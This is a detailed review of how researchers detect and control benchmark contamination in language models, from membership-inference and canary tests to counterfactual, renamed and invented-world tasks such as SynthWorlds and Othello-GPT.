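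A model might recognise an item that it cannot recite. The Data Contamination Quiz tests for this by showing the model the original item among reworded versions and asking which one belongs to the dataset. Uppadhyay and colleagues gave models the same 100 maths questions twice, changing only the dataset name in the prompt. The recognition rate changed by 1 point for one model and by 23 for another. Shi and colleagues found that neither this quiz nor guided completion did better than chance on single texts. Both had an AUC of about 0.49, where AUC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen seen text a higher score than an unseen one. Researchers usually use the quiz to judge whole datasets, which should be easier, but the dataset name would still affect the results.

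### Tests based on probability

Language models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on. But a cliché gets a high probability whether or not the model trained on that particular copy of it, so most methods adjust for how predictable the text is. One of the oldest takes a measure of how improbable the text is under the model and divides it by the text's size after ordinary file compression. Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, whose training data is open, and this one tied for best with an AUC of 0.68. Detection was much easier for GSM8K, where the better methods averaged 0.88. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no method significantly above chance on Pythia. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki and Kanoulas, 2026) reports about 0.5 for every method that uses only the model's answers.

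Older studies often reported much better results, but Wang and colleagues explain why readers should distrust them. The well-known WikiMIA benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as seen text and articles from after 2023 as unseen text. A simple classifier that looked only at which words an article contained, without consulting a language model, identified 94.7% of the old articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the new ones. Methods that did well on WikiMIA may therefore have been detecting how Wikipedia had changed. Shi and colleagues found that replacing carefully matched comparison texts with unmatched ones changed a method's AUC by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down.

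*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods that try to detect contamination by pooling weak signals over a whole benchmark. Across 25 models, they were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%). The most reliable method, LLM Dataset Inference, was right in 28 of 32 cases when it had unseen text from the same source for comparison. It produced false positives when the comparison text differed from the benchmark in ways other than being unseen. Another method, CoDeC, gave high contamination scores to both the part of a dataset that the model had trained on and the part it hadn't.

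Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, explain how little a negative result may mean. Let m be the number of items checked, and let e be the distance between the average scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. For a test with a 5% false-positive rate, the smallest leaked share that it will catch 80% of the time is roughly

α ≈ 2.49 / (e√m)

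With e = 0.5, α is 0.50 for 100 items and 0.16 for 1,000. Text2World has 101 test items, so an audit with e = 0.5 could easily miss a leak of 40 of them. These values are optimistic, because when Shihab and colleagues used the formula to choose sample sizes, the tests detected the contamination between 1% and 74% of the time instead of the intended 80%.

They also trained a small model on reading-comprehension questions in several forms. On their scale, the trace was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases, and −0.01 when the model had seen only the answers, indistinguishable from no exposure. This check could therefore miss a leaked answer key, even though that kind of leak would help a model most.

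A neater test uses the order of the items. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that the order of questions in a published file is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other. The evaluator computes the probability of the whole file in its published order and in, for example, 99 random shuffles. If the published order has the highest probability, p is 0.01. An advantage of this test is that it requires no unseen comparison text. But it detects only the published file itself, so it misses paraphrases, reformatted copies and questions that leaked one at a time. It would also mislead on a benchmark that runs from easy to hard, because that order is not arbitrary.

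### Marker strings

Benchmark makers can put a unique string of characters, often called a canary, in their files. Model developers can then filter out files that contain it, and evaluators can test for contamination by checking whether a model reproduces it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this method depends on the developer's cooperation. A developer who wants a high score can ignore the string, and a forum post that copies a question will probably omit it.

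A match can be hard to interpret, as *AgentFairBench* (2026) shows. The same string appears in its public repository and on every item of an unpublished test set. The check also accepts near-copies of the string, in case a model gets a character wrong. Because the model could have learned the string from the repository, a match points to a leak of the private items only if the developer never had access to the repository, which an outsider can hardly establish.

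*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) proposes a subtler marker, a statistical pattern in the wording of the questions. Training on the questions leaves a trace of the pattern in the model, and a statistical test for that trace gives a p-value. In the experiments, the evidence grew stronger with the number of exposures and with the gain in the model's score, which is the effect evaluators care about. The pattern has to be added before a benchmark is released, so the method can't help with benchmarks that are already public.

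### Newer items and fresh items

Test questions are safely outside the training data if they were written after the model's release. The stated training cutoff is a less reliable date. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) notes that this cutoff usually describes pretraining, and that developers may add later material in post-training. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a cutoff of January 2025 but came out in February 2026, so the problems from the July 2025 physics olympiad could have been in its training data.

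A lower score on newer items is also ambiguous. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that three models did better on competition problems from before their cutoffs, and treats this as a sign of contamination. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports a similar fall on AIME, an American maths competition, from 58.5% on the 1983–2024 problems to 36.7% on those from 2025, but attributes it to harder problems. The model finished its reasoning on fewer of the new problems, but was always right when it did finish. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model that half remembers a problem will probably finish sooner.

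This is why the comparison with fresh items of the same kind needs a baseline. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) deliberately contaminated a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by training it on 200 public science questions until it had memorised them. They tested the model on those questions and on 100 fresh ones, both before and after this training.

| | Public questions | Fresh questions | Gap |
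|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the public questions | 0.625 | 0.53 | 0.095 |
| After | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Change | 0.375 | 0.21 | 0.165 |

Memorising these questions accounts for 0.16 of the final gap of 0.26, after rounding. The other 0.10 was there before this training, perhaps because the public questions were easier, and it would have remained if the training had taught the model nothing but general science. The bottom row shows the same effect. Training raised the public score by 0.375 and the fresh score by 0.21, and the difference is the extra gain on the questions included in the training.

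The result depends on the baseline. The public questions are old and widely available, so the model may have seen some of them earlier. If it did, the 0.10 includes older recall that the subtraction removes. An outsider without a copy of the model from before the contamination must use another model as the baseline. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.845 and 0.81, a gap of only 0.035, which would put recall at about 0.22. With 100 fresh questions, the standard error on the 0.74 alone is about 0.04.

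A more serious problem is that the subtraction treats the gain of 0.21 on fresh questions as skill. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose from 66% to 87.9% on that half and to 87.3% on the half it had not seen. The score on a related benchmark stayed flat, which suggests the gain was specific to MuSR, though this evidence is weaker because that score was close to guessing throughout. A check against fresh items would find a gap of only 0.6 points, which would make the benchmark look almost uncontaminated. The gap therefore gives, at best, a lower bound on how much the training data inflated the score.

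### Exposure and benefit

Finding an item in the training data does not show that the model gained from it. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) used the recognition quiz on SARA, a set of tax-law cases, and got minimum contamination estimates from 24.5% for GPT-4o to 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. They then tested the models in one setting where the model read the statutes and answered directly, and another where it only translated the facts into the programming language Prolog and a separate program applied tax rules that people had already coded.

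Nine models have a contamination estimate and results in both settings. Their accuracy ranged from 10.4% to 82.3% when they calculated the tax themselves, and from 81.3% to 87.5% when they only translated. Kordjamshidi and colleagues describe the relation between contamination and accuracy as weak in the translation setting. The differences in accuracy there are small, but they track contamination consistently. On the yes-or-no cases, the correlation across the nine models is about 0.75 with translation and 0.70 without. Still, with translation, accuracy varies by less than 5 points while estimated contamination varies by 66, so whatever the models learned from SARA could not have helped them much there. The direct answers don't prove a benefit either, because the newer models have both more exposure and more skill at arithmetic.

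### Why the facts of a world escape these checks

A question written today about a route through Manhattan would pass every check for leaked items, even though the training text describes the street grid. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting the exact questions from a corpus leaves behind discussions and fragments of solutions that can still point to the answer. Maps and travel guides can do the same for questions about real places.

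Better versions of the same checks would not help much. Searching by meaning could find descriptions of Manhattan in the training data, but it would find plenty for any well-known place and would not show whether the model used them. A probability test needs comparable material that the model hasn't seen, and any city comparable to Manhattan has been written about too. Comparing scores on old and fresh questions is even less suitable, because knowledge of the street grid raises both scores and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. A model that answers entirely from stored facts about Manhattan could therefore show no gap.

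The same is true of Text2World. Even if a particular PDDL file was not in a model's training data, that data will still have included many statements that a robot must be in a room before it can leave. To test whether the model can work out unfamiliar rules, the evaluator has to use a world where some of the usual rules are different.

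## Changing a realistic task so that recall stops helping

Evaluators commonly alter a task in one of three ways so that a remembered answer no longer helps. Take the question of whether Reno is west of Los Angeles. An evaluator could change a rule, for example by telling the model that "west" now means "south", which changes the right answer from yes to no. They could change the names, describing the region to the model but calling Reno "Velmar" and Los Angeles "Oskin". Or they could keep the wording of the question and substitute two other cities.

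| Alteration | What changes | What stays the same | How stored knowledge may still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a rule | The right answers | The general procedure | The model may have practised the changed version too |
| Change the names | The labels | The structure and the solution | The model may recognise the structure |
| Refill a template | The people, places or objects | The concept and the sentence pattern | Knowledge of the concept helps with every version |

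The fall in score after such a change measures recall's contribution only if the altered task is otherwise no harder than the original, which is often in doubt.

### Changing a rule

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function that turns an input x into an answer y under conditions w:

y = f_w(x)

"Reasoning or Reciting?" describes a task as an input x evaluated under a "world model" w. The term here means the conditions of the task, such as the number base, not a representation inside the network. Fresh questions change x and keep w, while a counterfactual task changes w. For example, 35 + 47 is 82 in base 10 and 83 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. The method of adding digits and carrying is the same in both.

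"Reasoning or Reciting?" (2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks with a changed rule. A model could fail because it had missed the instruction, so the tests included a comprehension check, an easier question that also depends on the changed rule. In base 9, the check asks which number follows a given one, such as 18 (the answer is 20). In chess, it asks where the knights and bishops start. These are some of GPT-4's results, in percent, when prompted to think step by step.

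| Task | Usual version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Output of a program, with lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Legality of a chess opening, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Positions of objects in a room, with directions turned by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Finding a card in the game SET, with one rule inverted | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
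| Notes of a well-known melody, in another key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Logical deduction, from premises that contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

GPT-4's chess score was close to the 50% that guessing gives, so it had almost no ability to judge openings from the new starting position, although it could state that position perfectly. In the turned room it did worse than the 17% that guessing gives, probably because it slipped back to the usual directions, which are wrong for every object after a half turn. On most tasks, though, the models stayed above chance, and models that did better on the usual version tended to do better on the changed one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models both reason and recite.

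Models also tended to do better when the changed rule was common in ordinary text. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. PaLM-2 did better with north and south swapped than with the usual directions (95% against 84%), perhaps because some plotting software reverses the vertical axis.

Wu and colleagues also take another result as a sign of memorisation, but it is less convincing. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, but from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so a stored table of sums is an unlikely explanation. A well-practised carrying procedure would also hold up better on longer numbers than a less practised one.

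The strongest evidence that GPT-4 had some usable method is how much it improved when given worked examples. One example raised its two-digit accuracy in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%. Sixteen examples raised its base 9 accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4%, which cut the gap with base 10 from about 60 points to 11.5. Most of the gap therefore closed, though Wu and colleagues stress that some of it remained.

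These scores are now out of date, and later tests of the same idea have used other tasks. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained by reinforcement learning, with 7 and 3 billion parameters. Their accuracy was 74.8% and 64.2% on a balanced set of questions, but 41.2% and 36.0% on questions with premises contrary to fact. In their written reasoning, the models recited the familiar fact instead of applying the new premise. This helps identify the cause, because the drop alone could mean that the second set was harder.

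*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tests models with pictures of chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) boards in the starting position with one piece missing or replaced. The three models that reason before answering (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini) each scored above 26% when asked to count the pieces, while the two that do not scored below 10%. Longer reasoning seems to help a model notice that a familiar board has changed. But a model may also fail because it misreads the picture, so the test is a poor measure of how much the models know about chess.

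### Changing the names

Blocksworld is a standard planning puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time from one arrangement to another. The model reads the rules and the starting position in PDDL, the planning language used in Text2World, and writes a list of actions. Mystery Blocksworld has the same states and permitted moves, but different names for the actions and relations. "Pick up a, stack a on b" might become "zorb a, flim a b", and the rules define what must be true before zorbing and what is true after. A program that plans by searching through the states performs identically on both.

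*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) explains that disguising a task with replacement names is meant to reveal whether models use common-sense knowledge when they plan. It distinguishes deceptive names from non-specific ones, such as random strings. Neither kind helps the model, but a deceptive name can also mislead it because the word already means something else.

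Early language models did very badly on disguised problems, and some solved none. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, provide the most useful comparison with newer models. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight planning domains, and replaced every action, relation and object name with a random string. The problems were much harder than those in PlanBench, an older test. Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks in the new set and at most five in PlanBench. A separate program checked every plan.

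| System | All problems solved, usual names (of 360) | Random names | Blocksworld solved, usual names (of 45) | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

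With random names, GPT-4.1's score fell to zero, GPT-5's fell by about a quarter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by less than 6%. The collapse on Mystery Blocksworld happened in older models, so it does not prove that current language models cannot plan.

But stored knowledge may still have helped even when the drop is small. Corrêa and colleagues could read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning, and they found that it often worked out which puzzle it had been given. For example, it recognised Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid, from its structure alone. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never identified the other four domains. Once a model recognises a puzzle, it can use any strategy it has learned for it.

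The results by domain suggest that recognising a domain did not help Gemini 3.1 Pro much. With random names, the number of problems it solved fell from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised, and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised. If recognition had been helping, it should have lost fewer problems in the first group, but it lost seven in each. The domains differ in other ways, so this is not conclusive, but it fits Corrêa and colleagues' view that recall of the domain cannot explain the whole result.

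Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote far more reasoning on the renamed problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. According to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the smaller model QwQ-32B does well on both versions of Blocksworld, but its successful solutions typically take 15,000 to 20,000 tokens on the disguised version, much more than on the usual one. A tight limit on reasoning would therefore produce a bigger drop in accuracy.

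### Refilling a template

A template is a sentence pattern with gaps for people, objects or places. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) uses 880 templates to test simple concepts in 11 areas, including social relations, physical interactions and spatial relations. Filling each template five times produced 4,374 items. Its software can restrict the fillers, for instance to non-Western names, or replace objects with made-up words.

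New fillers remove one kind of recall but leave another. A model may have read that foxes chase rabbits so often that it prefers "The fox chased the rabbit" to the reverse without considering any situation. EWoK prevents this by pairing two contexts with two target sentences:

- C₁: The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left.
- C₂: The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right.
- T₁: The piano is right of Ali.
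- T₂: The piano is left of Ali.

A model that follows the scene should satisfy both

P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

where P(T | C) is the probability it gives to the target after reading the context. Each comparison has the same target on both sides. If the model likes T₁ because pianos are often on the right in its training text, that preference raises both sides and cannot decide the answer.

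Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, and all of them did worse overall than people. The models did best on social interactions and worst on spatial relations. Their accuracy correlated strongly with surface features, including sentence length, word frequency and the score of a simple baseline that ignores word order. Human accuracy correlated with these features weakly or not at all. So the paired design removes the preference for a familiar sentence, but not every effect of wording.

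Refilling templates gives weaker protection against a leaked benchmark than it appears to. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of a puzzle set, its score rose almost as much on the other half. EWoK's five versions share their templates, so a model trained on one version could plausibly improve on the other four. Using made-up objects would not help much, because the sentence patterns would stay the same.

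Some edits change what is true in the scene. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues made small changes to conversations, such as turning "he didn't" into "he did" in a reply about whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and then asked yes-or-no questions about the scene. In the hand-edited part of the benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B was right on 74.5% of the original conversations and 72.1% of the altered ones. But its "robust accuracy", which requires a correct answer to the original and to every altered version of it, was 49.0%.

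Robust accuracy guards well against lucky answers, but it should be compared with a baseline. If a model is right 72% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all three versions of a question right only 37% of the time, even if the edits have no effect on it. Vashistha and colleagues also found that several models strongly favoured one answer. GPT-3.5 was right on 93.7% of the questions whose answer was no, but only 52.7% of those whose answer was yes. This is a milder form of the bias in the program that always answers "stay", and robust accuracy penalises it whenever an edit reverses the answer.

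### Two versions of the same world

A renamed puzzle is small enough to describe in a prompt. The parallel worlds in SynthWorlds, by Gu and colleagues, extend renaming to a body of documents about as interconnected as an encyclopaedia.

Gu and colleagues began with Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as subject, relation and object, such as "Ryan Reynolds, born in, Vancouver". They followed links between facts, starting from popular Wikipedia pages, and kept a densely connected part of the result. Then they renamed the people, places and organisations. Each name had to fit its type, so that a river's new name still sounded like a river's, and related names had to change together. For example, when Vancouver became Metronis, George Vancouver, whom the city is named after, became Altheon Metronis.

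A replacement name can reveal the original. Calling Tokyo "Torioka" would still suggest Japan, so the instructions forbade references to the real world. Gu and colleagues left out populations and measurements, since a height of 8,848 metres would identify a mountain as Everest. They also moved every date by 39 years. The writer Robert Silverberg, born on 15 January 1935, became Yardley Raleth Quor, born on 15 January 1974. The day and month stayed the same, so a solver could still use them as a clue.

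A language model next wrote the documents, beginning with the invented version. This order kept the model to the supplied facts, because its training data contained nothing about an invented country. A model writing about Austria might add something about Vienna from its training data. Replacing the invented names with the real ones then produced a matching real version of each document.

As a final safeguard, Gu and colleagues told a model that each invented page described something real under a false name and asked it to guess what. They removed every page whose real subject it guessed. This check took about half of the $372 they spent on building the two worlds. It was stricter than the test itself, because the test prompts never mention renaming. A more capable model might still identify pages that this one missed. Two researchers also compared 798 facts with the text of 28 pages and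 found no contradictions.

Each world has 6,290 documents. Gu and colleagues wrote 1,200 pairs of questions that need several facts from different pages, and 1,000 pairs of navigation tasks, in which a model has to get from one page to another by clicking links. They tested six models and defined the knowledge advantage gap as

KA = P(real) − P(synthetic)

where each P is the model's performance in one of the worlds. For questions, this is an F1 score from 0 to 100, based on the words that the model's answer shares with the correct one. For navigation, it is the percentage of target pages reached.

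GPT-5-mini's results on the questions show how much the gap depends on what the model is given.

| Setting | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| One search for documents before answering | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Searching and reasoning in alternation | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| All the necessary documents, plus distractors | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

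Without documents, the gap was 15.5 to 21.4 points in the four models with full question results. Nobody could answer questions about Metronis without documents, so the score on the invented questions is close to zero and the gap is essentially the score on the real questions. It measures how many of these facts a model can recall and combine, but not how much the model would rely on them if it had the documents.

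Allowing a single search widened the gap between real-world and invented-world scores in all four models. GPT-5-mini's gap grew by 4.0 points, but its relative disadvantage shrank because its invented-world score rose from zero to about half its real-world score. The search tool, which uses a language model to index the documents, was part of the problem. Its first five results contained 56% of the relevant documents for the real world but only 45% for the invented one. A model may do worse with unfamiliar names because it never received the right page.

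Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap in every case, to between 8.5 and 16.2 points. For GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gap narrowed because the score on the invented world rose a lot. For gpt-oss-20b, both scores were lower than after a single search, and the score on the real world fell further. Gu and colleagues attribute these drops to trouble with the prompt format. A smaller gap is not always an improvement, so anyone reporting KA should also give both scores.

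When the models received all the necessary documents, they did as well or better with invented names. GPT-5-mini scored 2.0 points higher with invented names, which is within the margin of error, and gpt-oss-20b scored 10.3 points higher, which is well outside it. Prior knowledge can therefore lower a model's score, and Gu and colleagues suggest that this happens because remembered facts distract the model from the documents it was given.

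Ambiguity may also be a reason, because outside knowledge probably makes some of the real questions unclear. One question depends on "the winner" of the Matteucci Medal, a physics prize that has gone to many people. The documents point to Philipp Lenard, but a model trained on text about other winners could treat the question as ambiguous. When the medal is renamed, its only winners are those the documents mention.

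### Shortcuts between pages

Navigation looks more like using a map. On each page, the model chooses a link or goes back, and it has at most 30 steps to reach the target. The shortest route is usually about five steps. The model sees only the page's links in one condition and can also read the page in the other.

| Model | Links only: real | Links only: invented | Gap | Gap with page text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
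| GPT-5-mini | 50.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 | 21.7 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 45.3 | 17.4 | 27.9 | 17.8 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 43.6 | 16.2 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 16.2 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.1 | 15.6 | 20.5 | 13.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.6 | 13.2 | 15.4 | 9.1 |

Most of the links-only gaps are between 20 and 30 points. Page text helped much more in the invented world, where it raised GPT-5-mini's success by 10.8 points, compared with 1.5 points in the real one, but it did not close the gap for any model.

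The models' written reasoning helps explain this. While navigating to a page about the Brussels metropolitan area, one model wrote that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. In the real world with links only, 48% of GPT-5-mini's steps and 60% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's named at least one entity that no visited page had mentioned. With page text, the rates fell to 35% and 15%. In the invented world they were zero, because there was nothing outside the documents to remember.

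This is direct evidence that the models were using stored facts about the world. As with Manhattan, such facts support the claim that a model holds a map of the real place. The claim that it can learn its way around an unfamiliar network depends instead on its score on the invented version, and 13 to 20% is not impressive.

Comparing the invented world with its real twin is more informative than testing the invented world alone. GPT-5-mini scored 38.1 in the invented world when it alternated between searching and reasoning, which by itself could mean that the reasoning was hard or that the model lacked background knowledge. It scored 54.3 in the real twin, which shows that the same chain of reasoning is easier with familiar names. With all the documents supplied, it scored 90.1, so it can do most of the reasoning, and the main difficulty is finding the evidence. These conclusions come from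 two kinds of task in one pair of worlds.

### Whether the altered task is simply harder

An altered task may be harder for reasons unrelated to recall. Adding in base 11 means handling an extra digit symbol, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. A better example, from Wu and colleagues, is that musicians often transpose a melody by first recalling it in the usual key and then shifting each note. A model that does the same has two steps instead of one, and could make mistakes in the second even if it understands transposition.

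It is easiest to see the problem by splitting the drop into two parts:

P(usual) − P(altered) = r + e

where r is the part due to lost recall and e is the part due to added difficulty. As with the recall-and-skill equation, one measurement cannot give two unknowns. Controls help by showing that e is small or by estimating it.

Comprehension checks remove one source of e, because a model that passes has understood the new rule. They cannot detect an extra step needed to apply it. GPT-4's perfect score on the starting squares in chess therefore rules out a misread instruction, but the model could still keep losing track of unfamiliar pieces.

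Renaming gives tighter control, since the problem and its shortest solution stay the same. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing 0, 25, 50, 75 and then 100% of the action and relation names with meaningless ones. It solved 67.5, 62.5, 47.5, 37.5 and 40.0% of them. The problems were otherwise identical, so longer plans or more blocks cannot explain the fall.

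Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model can interpret the vocabulary. That seems right, but ease of interpretation isn't the same as recall. The failures were malformed actions and actions that the rules did not allow at that point. A misspelt action name counted as a failed plan, so some of the drop may have come from errors in copying awkward strings. The sample is also small, and the fall from 67.5% to 40.0% amounts to only 11 problems. The experiment shows that names affect performance when the structure stays fixed, but it doesn't show why.

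A more revealing control compares alterations that should be about equally hard but differ in how common they are. Addition is not much easier in base 8 than in base 9, yet GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 38.6% in base 9. Exposure in training explains this difference much better than added difficulty does. However, exposure can teach a procedure as well as particular answers. A programmer who has practised base 8 will also be faster in it, without having to recall memorized answers.

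Worked examples or more time to reason can show whether a model lacks an ability or needs longer to use it. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse on altered tasks under time pressure but would manage them given enough time, though they did not test this. With worked examples, GPT-4 regained most of the performance it had lost in base 9. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched its usual planning score with random names, but it used much more reasoning to do so. Tests without the examples or the extra reasoning would have understated what both models could do.

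SynthWorlds offers the best answer to the objection about strangeness. When models were given all the documents, they did no worse with invented names than with real ones, which suggests that the invented names weren't hard to read or tell apart. So e was probably small for reading a few pages, unless interference from remembered facts in the real version hid it. Gu and colleagues' retrieval results are harder to interpret because the search tool also worked less well with the invented names.

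An evaluator can estimate e more directly by making the same alteration to material the model cannot recall. They could write a short story about unknown people with ordinary names, ask questions about it, and then repeat the test with strange names. If the score falls by 0.05, e is about 0.05. If the score on the original task fell by 0.20, subtracting e leaves about 0.15 for r. This assumes that strange names lower the score by the same amount in both tasks, so the story should resemble the original task in length and difficulty.

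These controls help avoid overestimating the role of recall, but a steady score doesn't prove that recall played no part. Wu and colleagues point out that a model could undo some alterations. If a logic problem about dogs becomes one about headphones, the model can turn the headphones back into dogs and reuse a memorised answer. They suggest this as one reason why performance on logical deduction held up so well under their changes. A model can recognise a task even when all its names have been changed, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with Blocksworld.

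An altered task works best when undoing the alteration is no easier than solving the problem from scratch. This favours changing the rules over changing names, but rule changes are also the most likely to make the task harder. Evaluators also don't know what text a commercial model was trained on, so whichever alteration they choose, they can only guess how often that text included base 9, Chess 960 or puzzles with scrambled names. Researchers can know what a model has seen only if they choose its training data.

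## Training a model from scratch on an invented world

The strictest control against recall is to train a new model without any web text. The researcher writes the rules of a small world, uses a program to generate every training sequence from them, and starts the network from random weights. The trained model cannot recall anything from outside its data. It may still memorise that data, but the researcher can count how many test sequences occur in it and so does not have to guess the share c in the recall-and-skill equation.

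### From written rules to a trained model

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a model trained from scratch on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Othello is a real game, not an invented one, but the model saw only these lists, and the researchers knew all the rules.

| Step | What the researcher has to choose | Choice for Othello-GPT |
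|---|---|---|
| Define states and moves | How complicated the world is | 64 squares, each black, white or empty |
| Generate sequences | Random or purposeful moves | Random games, and championship games for comparison |
| Split them | At random, or by holding back part of the world | At random, then again with one opening removed |
| Train | The size of the network and its starting weights | Eight layers, random weights |
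| Test legality | The top prediction, or all the probability | The top prediction |
| Probe | The labels, the kind of probe and the baseline | Disc colours, two kinds of probe, an untrained network |
| Intervene | Which states to write into the activations | Boards with one square changed, including impossible ones |

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, give a compact way to write down such a world:

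g = (B₀, V, U)

where B₀ is the starting state, V gives the legal moves in each state, and U gives the state that follows each move. For the frog on the lily pads, B₀ is pad 1, V rules out jumps off either end, and U updates the pad number. A program with these three parts can produce as many legal sequences as the researcher wants. It also records the true state after every move, and the probes need those records as labels.

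The state should be harder to compute than the frog's pad number, which a linear probe could recover directly from the calls. In Othello, a disc can change colour several times after a player places it, so its colour depends on later moves. Whether a square is occupied is still a simple function of the moves, so Li and colleagues trained their probes to predict the colours as well.

Training games generated with random moves reach states that sensible players avoid, while games generated with purposeful moves look more like the data people produce. Excluding a whole region of the invented world from training, such as every game with a certain opening, makes a harder test than splitting the games at random, though a random split is more convenient.

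### Legal moves and the number of possible games

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, in any direction, between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT has one token for each of the 60 playable squares, so a game is a sequence of up to 60 tokens. The model is not given the board's layout, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4.

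Li and colleagues chose the game because it is simpler than chess but has far too many possible games to memorise. If each turn offered only five legal moves, there would be 5¹¹, or about 49 million, different sequences of 11 moves. That is more than twice the 20 million games in the larger training set, and most games last about 60 moves.

One copy of the model was trained on the 20 million random games and another on championship games from two websites. A prediction counted as an error if the move the model rated most probable was illegal. On new games, the error rate was 93.29% for an untrained network, 5.17% for the model trained on championship games and 0.01% for the model trained on random games.

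The championship model's higher error rate probably reflects its smaller training set, about 112,000 games, more than the style of play. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that a GPT-2 model trained from scratch on 20,000 championship games made illegal moves 17.7% of the time, compared with 26.8% for one trained on 20,000 random games. Each model was tested on the kind of game it was trained on, and experts' games resemble one another, so a model can do well on them without learning much about unusual boards.

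Checking only the top prediction is also lenient. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up all the probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. The total stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% at move 58. A move sampled from the model's probabilities at that point would be illegal about one time in 14.

To test for memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a new model on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%, although none of the test sequences were in its training data. This rules out recall of whole games, but the model could still have relied on a collection of local rules. A white disc between an empty corner and a black disc looks the same whichever opening led to it, so the model could have learned any rule of that kind from the other three openings.

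### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations at one layer. Linear probes did poorly, with errors above 20% at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer, which can compute more complicated functions, did much better.

| Network | Lowest error, linear probe | Lowest error, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
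| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

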